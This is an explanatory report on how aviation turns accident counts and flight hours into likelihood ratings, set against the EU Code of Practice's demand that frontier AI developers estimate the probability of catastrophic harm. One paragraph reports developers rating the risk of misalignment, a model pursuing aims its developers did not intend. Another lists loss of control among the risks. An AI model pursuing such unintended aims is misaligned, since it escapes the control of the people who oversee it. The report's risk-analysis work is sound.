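# Where aviation risk likelihoods come from and why frontier AI lacks comparable frequency data

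## What a likelihood rating is, and who has to give one

A likelihood rating estimates, in numbers or words, how probable it is that a given danger will lead to a given harm. Organisations that run hazardous activities combine it with a rating of how bad the harm would be to decide which dangers they must reduce and which they can accept. Civil aviation works this way and can often base its ratings on records of past events. The European Union now asks for something similar from developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), but the harms in question include catastrophes that have never happened.

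An airport's instrument landing system, for example, includes a glide slope, a radio beam that leads an aircraft down to the runway at the right angle. If the beam fails completely while the aircraft is in cloud, the pilot breaks off the approach and nothing worse follows. If the beam keeps transmitting but gives misleading information, the pilot may fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Traffic Organization (ATO), the arm of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that runs air traffic control, classes the first outcome as minimal and the second as catastrophic in the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (July 2026).

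An assessor who needs a likelihood for that crash can draw on several sources. The ATO recommends beginning with earlier safety assessments of the same equipment. Technicians and controllers report equipment problems through voluntary programmes, and an official database, the Operations Network, records the number of air traffic operations. The assessor can also look up what happened after similar changes elsewhere in the system.

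Now suppose a company is about to release an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in software, and criminals might use it to attack businesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses this kind of risk as an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damages a year. To estimate X, the assessor can use the kinds of information listed in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of an EU code that deals with severe risks from general-purpose AI (GPAI). These include web searches, literature reviews, studies of competing models, incident databases, forecasts of general trends and interviews with experts. The assessor will also have evaluations, which test what the model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Some are sets of questions. In others, testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, or measure how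 much better people do at a task with the model's help.

All of this is relevant, but none of it records attacks carried out with the new model, because the company must complete its first full assessment before the model goes on the market. The list also includes no official count of AI use that an assessor could compare with the incidents, like the one the Operations Network provides for air traffic.

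### The terms

In the glide slope case, the hazard is the faulty beam and the effect is the crash. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), or Order 8040.4C, and the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) both define a hazard as a condition or an object that can cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, notes that people often confuse hazards with their consequences. In its example, a contaminated runway is the hazard and an aircraft running off the end is the consequence. One hazard can have several effects, and an assessor rates each separately because a mild effect that happens often can amount to more risk than a severe one that almost never happens.

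The ATO first rates severity, which is how bad the effect would be, without regard to how probable the effect is. The definition of "catastrophic", the top severity level, varies between documents. The ATO applies it to any accident with at least one death, while FAA Order 8040.4C requires three deaths, or the loss of a crewed aircraft with at least one death. Neither scale has a higher level, so an effect that killed a million people would get the same severity rating as a single fatal crash.

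The remaining terms matter most for the comparison with AI. Likelihood, in the FAA's air traffic manual, is an estimate of the probability that a hazard's effect will occur. Frequency is the observed rate of the effect, a known value that comes from monitoring and operational data. A frequency therefore requires both a count of events and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, such as flight hours or departures. (The manual's wording is not perfectly tidy. A few lines after separating the two terms, it also lists frequency as one component of likelihood.)

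The ATO uses likelihoods and frequencies at different times. Before it changes a procedure or installs new equipment, it estimates one likelihood for the current risk and another for the risk it expects to remain once safety measures are in place. After the change, it monitors how often the event happens and can compare that frequency with its prediction. Where enough data exist, past frequencies also inform the next likelihood estimate, so the two can look the same in aviation. But an assessor can estimate a likelihood without frequency data, and the developer of the hacking-capable model has to, at least for the damage that this particular model will cause.

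Aviation organisations make these ratings inside a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding hazards, rating their risk, controlling them and checking the result. The FAA's version has four components: a safety policy that assigns responsibilities, safety risk management, safety assurance (which uses data to check whether the controls work) and safety promotion, which includes training. During safety risk management, a panel rates each hazard by plotting it on a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood that gives each cell a risk level. The ATO uses three levels. It must reduce a high risk before going ahead with a change, can accept a medium risk but must monitor it, and can accept a low risk without restriction. A catastrophic effect that is extremely improbable counts as a medium risk, or as a high one if a single failure or a shared cause could bring it about.

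The organisation that provides the service normally does the rating. The ATO rates its own hazards because it runs air traffic control, while the FAA's regulatory offices generally do not rate hazards for individual companies. The EU similarly requires AI developers to assess their own models and report to the European AI Office.

### Three scales for the same judgement

ICAO's example scale has five levels, defined in words without numbers. "Frequent" means likely to occur many times, "occasional" likely to occur sometimes, "remote" unlikely but possible, "improbable" very unlikely, and "extremely improbable" almost inconceivable. The first four definitions also describe how often the event has happened before. A frequent event "has occurred frequently", a remote one "has occurred rarely", and an improbable one is "not known to have occurred". ICAO expects organisations to adapt the scale,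 and some add numbers.

The two FAA scales assign each word an expected rate. Order 8040.4C has seven bands, all per flight hour. The ATO scale has five, and an assessor chooses whether to apply them per air traffic operation, per flight hour or per hour of equipment operation. The table below omits ICAO's words because their definitions aren't enough to match them to rows.

| Expected rate of the effect | FAA Order 8040.4C | ATO manual (FAA) |
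|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Frequent | Frequent |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Frequent | Probable |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Infrequent | Remote |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Extremely infrequent | Remote |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Remote | Extremely remote |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Extremely remote | Extremely remote |
| 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 billion | Improbable | Extremely improbable |
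| Below 1 in 10 billion | Extremely improbable | Extremely improbable |

The same word can mean quite different things even within one agency. The ATO's "remote" band ends at one in 10 million, where the "remote" band in Order 8040.4C begins. An effect that an assessor expects once in two million flight hours is "remote" on the ATO's scale and "extremely infrequent" under the order. On ICAO's scale, its rating would depend partly on whether anyone knew of a past case.

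Both FAA documents also express the bands in calendar time. Order 8040.4C assumes 10 million flight hours a year, so "extremely improbable" means less than once in 1,000 years. In the ATO's version, it means less than once in 30 years for hazards that affect every operation in a domain of air traffic. Under the order, assessors can disregard an effect with a probability below 1 in 100 billion (10^-11), while the ATO sets that threshold at 1 in 100 trillion (10^-14).

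These differences matter little as long as each organisation keeps to one scale and gives the numbers alongside the words. When a scale has only words, a one-step difference in rating can change what the organisation must do. In ICAO's example of a tolerability table, a catastrophic effect rated "remote" is intolerable, and the organisation must act at once or stop the activity. The same effect rated "improbable" is tolerable, subject to mitigation and perhaps a management decision. Because ICAO explains "improbable" as "not known to have occurred", an unprecedented catastrophe could be rated tolerable for that reason alone, though the FAA warns assessors that a historical frequency of zero does not make the future likelihood zero.

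A risk matrix can also be filled in with a rating that no evidence supports. ICAO illustrates the method with an airline that wants to bring back aircraft after a long period of storage during the COVID-19 pandemic, with critical maintenance overdue. ICAO rates the case "occasional" and "hazardous", which together count as intolerable. It notes beside the example that no data or evidence supports the calculation, which is there only to demonstrate the procedure. The matrix would look the same if the rating had come from ten years of records, so a reader of any matrix has to ask where the likelihood came from.

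### What the EU asks of AI developers

The European Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Developers can meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act by other means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year after that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter at the time as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

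The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote this chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They worried that the legal test would cover many more. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

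"Systemic risk" is a term in the Act that has a different meaning elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the EU uses it to refer to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a template for developers' safety frameworks. The template's headings give an idea of the harms in question: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

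The Code gives signatories two duties concerning likelihood for each systemic risk they identify. Under Measure 3.3, they must model the risk using methods that are at least state of the art, build on scenarios of how the harm could come about, and take account of the information and evaluation results they have gathered. Under Measure 3.4, they must "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", the same two quantities that make up an aviation risk rating. Before the model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report containing these estimates and a detailed justification for treating the risk as acceptable.

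Measure 3.4 allows a risk estimate to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and to be expressed as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. Its examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a percentage range beside a range of damage in euros. The measure does not define "unlikely" as a rate or specify a unit of exposure, so two developers could use the word for risks that differ a thousandfold and both comply with the format requirements. In that respect it resembles ICAO's scale more than either of the FAA's.

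The Code also gives the probability estimate a fairly modest role in the decision to release. Under Measure 4.1, signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers, which they must define in terms of model capabilities. They may add the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other measures, but these are optional, so a developer can write a complete set of tiers without estimating the probability of any catastrophe. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Signatories may use other criteria only where tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not among those that the Code singles out by name. The decision must still take into account the whole risk analysis, including the probability estimate, and leave a safety margin for problems such as evaluations that fail to reveal everything a model can do.

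Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly state the thresholds in their own frameworks as capabilities too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has capability levels named High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels. Such a threshold marks the point at which a model could do something dangerous. It does not show whether, or how often, anyone will use the model that way, much as knowing that a glide slope can mislead a pilot does not show how often it will.

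Anthropic has gone further and directly rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In the ordinary sense of the words that is an increase, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, or which of the FAA's bands either rating would fall into.

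## How aviation turns reports and flight hours into a rate

A reader who wants to know what "remote" means in an FAA risk assessment can often ask for the arithmetic behind it. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024), written for teams that draw members from several parts of the agency, gives the formula:

likelihood = number of times the effect occurs ÷ exposure in flight hours

The numerator can be a count of past events or an estimate of future ones, as long as it covers the same period as the exposure. When it is a count, the result is a frequency. Most of the work is deciding which events and flight hours to include, and a mistake about either can move a hazard to a different row of the risk matrix.

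### Where the events come from

Accidents are the easiest events to count because the law defines them and requires operators to report them. Part 830 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines an accident as an occurrence that kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages the aircraft, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. The operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. Operators must also report a short list of serious incidents this way, including in-flight fires and flight control failures.

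The European Union requires reports on a wider range of events. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report within 72 hours any listed type of occurrence that could pose a significant risk to safety, even when nobody was hurt.

Mandatory reporting systems capture nearly every fatal airline accident, since an airline could hardly hide one. They capture less serious events less reliably, because somebody has to notice the event, recognise that the rules cover it, and be willing to report what may have been their own mistake. The definitions also exclude some events. Under the US rule, damage confined to a single engine is not "substantial", so an engine failure in flight may not count as an accident.

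Voluntary systems pick up many events that fall below these thresholds. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and others can file a confidential report about an incident they saw or took part in, and the FAA offers them limited immunity from penalties. The ASRS database keeps their accounts in their own words, with identifying details removed, and analysts add codes so researchers can search them. Researchers can find causes in these accounts that a count of incidents would not show, such as two flights having similar call signs.

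These reports make a poor numerator, though, because NASA does not verify them and nobody knows what share of all incidents they represent. Immunity gives pilots who may have broken a rule more reason to file than pilots who merely saw something odd. Publicity about a hazard can also increase reports of it even when the hazard has not become more common. ASRS places caveats at the front of each set of 50 records it publishes and warns users not to infer from the reports how common a problem is. At best, a count of credible reports gives the minimum number of incidents that occurred.

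A survey could avoid this problem by choosing pilots at random, whereas people who file ASRS reports select themselves. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review of a NASA survey programme, explains that valid statistical conclusions about a population require probability sampling. In the simplest version, every possible group of a given size has the same chance of selection.

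Many US airlines run a voluntary reporting scheme called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews the reports and can follow up on details, which isn't possible with an anonymous database. The committee still learns only of events that employees choose to report. The ATO runs similar programmes for controllers and technicians, and the FAA combines controllers' reports with those from airlines to get a fuller picture. An analyst who combines them has to avoid counting an incident twice when both a pilot and a controller report it.

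Automatic records do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. In flight data monitoring, an airline downloads speeds, altitudes and control positions from its aircraft, and software flags any value outside a set limit, such as too steep a descent close to the runway. European rules require this for large airliners, while US programmes are voluntary. Analysts can also use tracks from radar and ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, to calculate how close two aircraft came to each other.

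These records also cover flights on which nothing happened, so events and exposure can come from the same source. But the software detects only the events it has been programmed to detect. If a crew mishears an instruction but stays within every limit, flight data monitoring will show a normal flight. ADS-B tracks omit aircraft without a working transmitter, and neither kind of record shows what the people involved were thinking.

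Safety teams often use several sources at once because each misses something different. The FAA suggests accident data, pilot deviations, and the mandatory and electronic reports of air traffic occurrences. Teams can add these together only if the sources use the same labels for the same kinds of event, so the ATO recommends a common taxonomy.

### What to divide by

The best unit of exposure is the one that tracks a hazard's opportunities to cause harm. FAA Order 8040.4C contrasts an aircraft system failure with landing gear collapse after a hard landing. The system can fail at any time during the flight, so flight hours are the natural unit. The gear can collapse this way only on landing, however long the flight, so a panel should count flights.

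The choice can greatly change the rate. In the order's example, one aircraft lands once every 12 hours and another makes 12 landings an hour. Even if every landing is equally safe, the second aircraft would have 144 times as many gear collapses per flight hour.

The ATO applies the same reasoning to air traffic. The number of operations is often the best unit for a control tower or a busy approach-control facility. Flight hours may work better over the ocean, where aircraft spend hours in one controller's airspace. The rate for new equipment is per hour of operation.

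The matrix in Order 8040.4C uses flight hours, so a team that has counted something else, such as flights, must convert. According to the FAA, large US airlines flew about 18 million hours and 9 million flights a year in the decade to 2018, an average of about two hours per flight. An event that happens once in a million flights therefore happens about once in two million flight hours.

Each of those flights involves one takeoff and one landing, which makes one operation per hour. For these airlines, a rate per operation therefore equals the rate per flight hour. The FAA's air traffic manual calls the close match a coincidence and warns that the units are not interchangeable. For general aviation, which covers private flying and most other flying outside the airlines, the order gives an example with 80 million operations in 20 million flight hours. At that ratio, one event per million operations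 equals four per million flight hours.

Exposure should also leave out time when the hazard could not have caused the effect. If a hazard exists only when aircraft fly under instrument flight rules, the FAA tells teams to count only those hours. If a fault mattered only in icing conditions, and aircraft spent a tenth of their flight time in them, dividing by all flight hours would make the rate look ten times lower than it is in those conditions.

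ICAO counted 95 accidents in scheduled commercial aviation in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 46 accidents in 40.6 million flights that year, or 1.13 per million. Departures and flights are nearly the same, so the rates differ mainly because the two organisations define accidents differently. ICAO includes serious injuries aboard undamaged aircraft, as can happen in turbulence, whereas IATA counts only accidents with major damage to the aircraft. Both rates also combine all causes and include many accidents in which nobody died, so an assessor can't use either as the likelihood of a particular hazard's catastrophic effect.

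### A worked example

Suppose a fault in the cabin pressure system has forced aircraft of the large US airlines into emergency descents 12 times in ten years. The event is invented, but the exposure is based on FAA figures. We measure exposure in flight hours because the system runs throughout the flight. At 18 million flight hours a year, the ten-year total is 180 million.

12 ÷ 180,000,000 = 6.7 × 10^-8 per flight hour

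That is about one event in 15 million flight hours. But 12 is a small count, and another decade with exactly the same underlying risk might have produced eight events or 17. The FAA recommends the Poisson distribution for discrete events of this kind when they are independent of one another. If λ is the expected number of events, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^-λ ÷ k!

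An analyst can use this to find which values of λ fit a count of 12. If the true expected number were 6.2, 12 or more events would occur in a decade only 2.5% of the time. If it were 21.0, 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. These two values are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. Dividing them by 180 million hours gives a range from 3.4 × 10^-8 to 1.2 × 10^-7 events per hour.

| | Rate per flight hour | FAA Order 8040.4C | ATO manual (FAA) |
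|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 3.4 × 10^-8 | Remote | Extremely remote |
| Best estimate | 6.7 × 10^-8 | Remote | Extremely remote |
| Upper end of the interval | 1.2 × 10^-7 | Extremely infrequent | Remote |

The same 12 events are "remote" on one FAA scale and "extremely remote" on the other. Both scales have a boundary at 10^-7, one event in 10 million hours, and the interval crosses it. A panel that picks the row containing the best estimate is following the procedure, but the data are also compatible with the next row up.

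The FAA lets analysts report this uncertainty but doesn't include it in the rating. Order 8040.4C says analysts should describe the limitations of their analysis, which may include the margin of error if they can calculate it. When a result is close to the line between two risk levels, the FAA also suggests adding the probabilities of all more severe effects to that of the effect being rated. The total is the chance of an outcome at least that bad, and it can move a borderline hazard into the higher risk level.

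With 12 events, the 95% interval runs from 48% below the estimate to 75% above it. Having 120 events in the same number of hours would narrow the interval to between about 17% below and 20% above.

If the 12 events had been gear collapses, the panel would have divided 12 by 90 million landings to get 1.3 × 10^-7 per landing. The ATO scale accepts rates per operation, so the rating would rise from "extremely remote" to "remote". Under Order 8040.4C, the panel would convert the result to flight hours and get 6.7 × 10^-8 per flight hour again.

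Using calendar time can cause a similar error. The airlines in the example have 1.2 events a year, and the order's calendar table lists an effect that happens more than once a year as "extremely infrequent". But that table assumes 10 million flight hours a year, and these airlines fly 18 million. At their rate, the expected number of events in 10 million hours is 0.67, or one every 18 months, which is "remote", the same answer as before. The FAA allows teams to substitute their own exposure figure and explain it, and a team assessing these airlines would have to do so.

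The yearly figure is also only an average. With 1.2 events expected, the Poisson formula gives a 30% chance of a year with none, so one year without events would be weak evidence that the fault had gone away.

For rare events, an analyst can treat a rate per hour as the probability of an event in one hour. In an FAA example, a rate of 0.01 engine shutdowns per flight hour means a probability of 0.00995 that at least one will happen in an hour. At a rate of 0.5, the probability is only 0.39, because some hours would contain more than one shutdown. The FAA considers the approximation acceptable up to a rate of about 0.03, which is far above any rate in the table.

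### How the ATO set its bands

The ATO used the same kind of fraction to set the boundaries of its likelihood bands. For each severity level, analysts counted occurrences over ten years in several databases. They divided that count by the number of air traffic operations or flight hours in those years, taken from the Operations Network or the NTSB's database, and adjusted the result for expected traffic growth. According to the FAA, they then mapped this historical data to Advisory Circular 25.1309-1, an established engineering standard for designing aircraft systems.

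The resulting boundaries fall by a factor of 100 each time. Real counts seldom produce such regular steps, so the engineering standard and a preference for round numbers probably shaped the bands along with the data. The ATO's 10^-14 threshold for disregarding an effect cannot be an observed rate, because large US airlines would need more than five million years to fly 10^14 hours.

Past accidents also influence how much risk the FAA will accept. In Order 8040.4C, the FAA used accident data to draw the lines between low, medium and high risk. It drew separate lines for commercial and general aviation, and based the commercial ones only on the operations of large airlines. A hazard's position on the matrix therefore reflects both the events used to calculate its rate and the wider accident history against which the FAA judges that rate.

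### When past flights can be counted together

The worked example combines ten years of flights by different airlines, crews and aircraft. That makes sense only if the flights form a reasonable reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to count together. At a minimum, the aircraft and operations should be alike, conditions should have stayed roughly the same, and one event should not make another more likely.

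The FAA illustrates what can happen when the operations differ by comparing accidents over 12 years at airports with and without a control tower.

| Airports | Operations (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tower | 397.69 | 2,760 | 6.94 |
| Without a tower | 595.04 | 7,337 | 12.33 |
| All | 992.73 | 10,097 | 10.17 |

The combined rate is very precise because it is based on about 10,000 accidents, but it is 47% too high for airports with a tower and 18% too low for those without. A shift in traffic between the two groups could also change the combined rate, even if neither group became safer or more dangerous. For example, the rate would fall to about 9.6 if traffic were split evenly between them.

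The FAA calculates that the probability of the difference arising by chance is effectively zero. This doesn't prove that towers prevent accidents, because better pilots may tend to use airports with towers. An analyst can separate the two explanations with a Poisson regression, which estimates how the expected number of accidents changes with one condition while holding others constant. This requires data on the other conditions, such as pilots' experience, for many flights.

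Regulation makes airline flights more alike. Through type certification, a regulator approves an aircraft design, and every aircraft built under that approval must conform to the design. An analyst can therefore learn about one aircraft from the hours flown by others of the same type. Crews and controllers also follow standard procedures, so an approach in Denver is much like one in Atlanta. When a dangerous defect appears, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify all the affected aircraft.

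A mandatory fix keeps the fleet uniform, but it also makes the older records less relevant. Suppose that a faulty valve caused nine of the 12 pressure failures and a directive has since replaced it. If the new valve works, the other three events are the better guide to the future. They give a rate of 1.7 × 10^-8, with a 95% interval from 3.4 × 10^-9 to 4.9 × 10^-8. This estimate is less certain because it uses fewer events. The top of its interval is 14 times the bottom, compared with about three times for the original 12 events. The analyst also has to show that the fix worked. The ATO lets panels count a control as reducing risk only if it is already in use and has proved effective.

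Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Order 8040.4C treats every flight hour as a separate trial with the same probability of failure, but aircraft share software, parts, training and weather. The ATO gives the example of a system whose backup computer runs the same software as the main one, so a single bug can disable both. Across a fleet, a shared fault can produce several events close together, as it did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If the 12 pressure failures came from three or four such faults, the Poisson interval would be too narrow.

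The conditions are also hard to meet when an aircraft type is new. Twenty new aircraft flying 3,000 hours each will accumulate 60,000 hours in their first year. At the rate in the worked example, the expected number of pressure failures in that time is 0.004. Even if the new type's failure rate were ten times higher, the fleet would have a 96% chance of finishing the year without one. The airline would learn almost nothing about this fault from the first year of service, and would have to decide how far the record of older types applies.

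Traffic growth can change the rate per flight hour. For most equipment failures, twice as many flights should mean about twice as many failures, so the rate stays the same. But a collision involves two aircraft, so doubling the number in a block of airspace roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. Unless controllers or procedures offset this, the collision rate per flight hour will rise with traffic, and a rate calculated from earlier, lighter traffic will be too low.

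Missing reports affect every calculation of this kind. The FAA warns that a facility may have had unreported incidents that could have led to a collision. If airlines had reported only half of the pressure failures, the true count would be 24 and the rate 1.3 × 10^-7, which is above the band boundary and just outside the 95% interval. That interval allows for chance but not for missing events, and a longer record would not correct this if the same share went unreported. Better reporting can also make a hazard appear to grow. If an airline's crews began reporting twice the share of these failures, the calculated rate would double even though flying had become no more dangerous.

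## How aviation rates events it has never counted

The worked example calculated a rate by dividing twelve cabin pressure failures by 180 million flight hours. If the airlines had recorded no failures, the same formula would have given a rate of zero, however few hours they had flown. But the number of hours matters, because a longer run without a failure is harder to explain by luck. An analyst can use the hours to calculate how high the true rate could be before such a run would be surprising.

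### How much an empty record can show

Suppose the event has a probability p of happening in any one trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without an event is then:

(1 − p)^n

The analyst looks for the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of an empty record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

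When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an event has not occurred in n flight hours, the statistical rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its hourly rate. At any higher rate, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. Ten years of flying by the large US airlines without a pressure failure would give an upper bound of 1.7 × 10^-8 per hour. FAA Order 8040.4C classes that rate as "remote", three bands away from "extremely improbable".

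The table shows how long those airlines would have to fly without an event, at 18 million hours a year, to support lower rates.

| Upper bound per flight hour | Event-free hours needed | Years of large US airline flying |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 1.7 |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 17 |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 167 |
| 10^-10 | 30 billion | 1,667 |

167 years is longer than powered flight has existed. Including the rest of the world's airlines would shorten the time needed to about 37 years, assuming 40.6 million flights a year at two hours each, but the total would combine hundreds of designs and several generations of equipment. A single aircraft type with 1,000 aircraft in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. So when an aviation document gives a catastrophe a likelihood of one in a billion flight hours, that number can't be a frequency observed for a single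 aircraft type.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing cannot feasibly measure the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight control computer that must have no more than a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or 10^-10 failures per hour. At that rate, a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years.

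Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid the wait by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will seldom fail together, but nobody could confirm the independence without testing for as long as before. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

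Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a rational observer should believe after watching a program run for T hours without failing. If the observer began with no view about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, the probability that the program will survive another t hours is:

T ÷ (T + t)

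After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting a million. An observer can justify more confidence only if they had it before the test, based on how the developers built the program or how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a short test adds little to this prior confidence, so almost all the support for a claim of extreme reliability has to come from outside the test.

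### Where one in a billion comes from

The numerical target most often associated with aviation safety applies to aircraft systems such as flight controls and hydraulics. Manufacturers must show that a failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable". The FAA's current guidance on how to show this, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the target back to Concorde.

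British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused 10% of them, which gave a target for all such failures together of one in 10 million hours. Checking every possible failure against a shared total proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft would have no more than 100 different ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe and divided the total equally:

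10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Only the first number resembles a frequency. The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was a convenient assumption. In the 1988 edition of the circular, the FAA described the resulting criteria as based on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents. That fairly describes the origin of the overall target, but the figure of once in a billion hours for a particular failure is a limit that designers must meet, not an observed rate.

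The FAA still uses the limit and now defines "extremely improbable" in two ways. In words, it means a failure condition that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. In numbers, it means an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. To calculate that average, the manufacturer divides the failures it predicts over the life of the whole fleet by the hours it expects the fleet to fly. The calculation is the same as for observed events, except that both numbers are forecasts.

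The phrase "on the order of" lets the FAA accept a result up to three times the limit, and occasionally more, because component failure data are not precise enough for exact answers. A calculated probability is also not enough by itself, so a manufacturer that calculates 10^-9 has not met the requirement if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA does not regard the figure as a goal or a prediction for the accident rate.

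### Building a small number from larger ones

Engineers usually calculate a number this small with a fault tree. They start with the catastrophe at the top and work downwards, asking what would have to fail to cause it. They add the probabilities of two failures if either would be enough, and multiply them if both must happen together.

The FAA gives an example for an unnamed system on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. One path to catastrophe needs two failures. The first, A1, happens at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, so its probability during a flight is 2.5 × 10^-7. The second, L1, is latent, meaning nobody notices when it happens. It happens at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is already present can reach 4 × 10^-3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10^-9 per flight.

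The example has seven such combinations. In the table below, A marks a failure during the flight and L marks a latent one.

| Failures that must coincide | Calculation | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 2.5 × 10^-7 × 4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
| A2 and L3 | 5 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-10 |
| A4 and L3 | 2.5 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |
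| A2 and A5 | 5 × 10^-5 × 2.5 × 10^-6 | 1.3 × 10^-10 |
| A2, L1 and L2 | 5 × 10^-5 × 4 × 10^-3 × 5 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-10 |
| A3 and L4 | 1.6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-12 |
| Any of them | Sum | 2.2 × 10^-9 |

Dividing the sum by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, just inside the limit, but the design still fails the FAA's requirements. L1 can go undetected for so long that its probability exceeds a separate limit of one in 1,000. A2 also happens too often, given that the design would then depend on a part that may already have failed.

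The calculation uses failure rates between 10^-7 and 2 × 10^-5 per hour, so it doesn't require a billion hours of data. By the rule of three, 30 million hours without a failure would be enough to support even the lowest rate. A manufacturer can often collect that much experience because the same valve or sensor may fly on thousands of aircraft. The fault tree combines these observable rates to estimate one that nobody can observe, assuming that the failures are independent.

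The result depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are independent. If one in every 100 occurrences of A2 also disabled the part whose latent failure is L3, perhaps because the two share a power supply, the probability of losing both in one flight would be 5 × 10^-5 × 0.01, or 5 × 10^-7. That is 2 × 10^-7 per hour, 200 times the limit, even though neither part has become less reliable. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as fire, leaking fluid, a common sensor or a maintenance error repeated on both parts, but these studies depend on engineers thinking of the connection.

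The other inputs also vary in quality. Manufacturers may use a list of accepted probabilities for weather and flight conditions without justifying them further. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the FAA lists one value of 10^-2 per flight from in-service observation and another of 4 × 10^-6 from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. If a fault matters only when a stall warning is needed, this 2,500-fold difference could move its estimated likelihood by three bands.

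Some inputs have no number. Testers cannot try every state of a complex program, so the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined way of writing, checking and documenting software that is stricter when the possible consequences are worse. This makes errors less likely but does not measure how often they occur. The FAA also exempts certain failures of emergency lighting and evacuation equipment, such as slides, from the probability requirements, because evacuations can arise from too many different circumstances for anyone to determine their probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment instead.

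### Calculating the risk of collision

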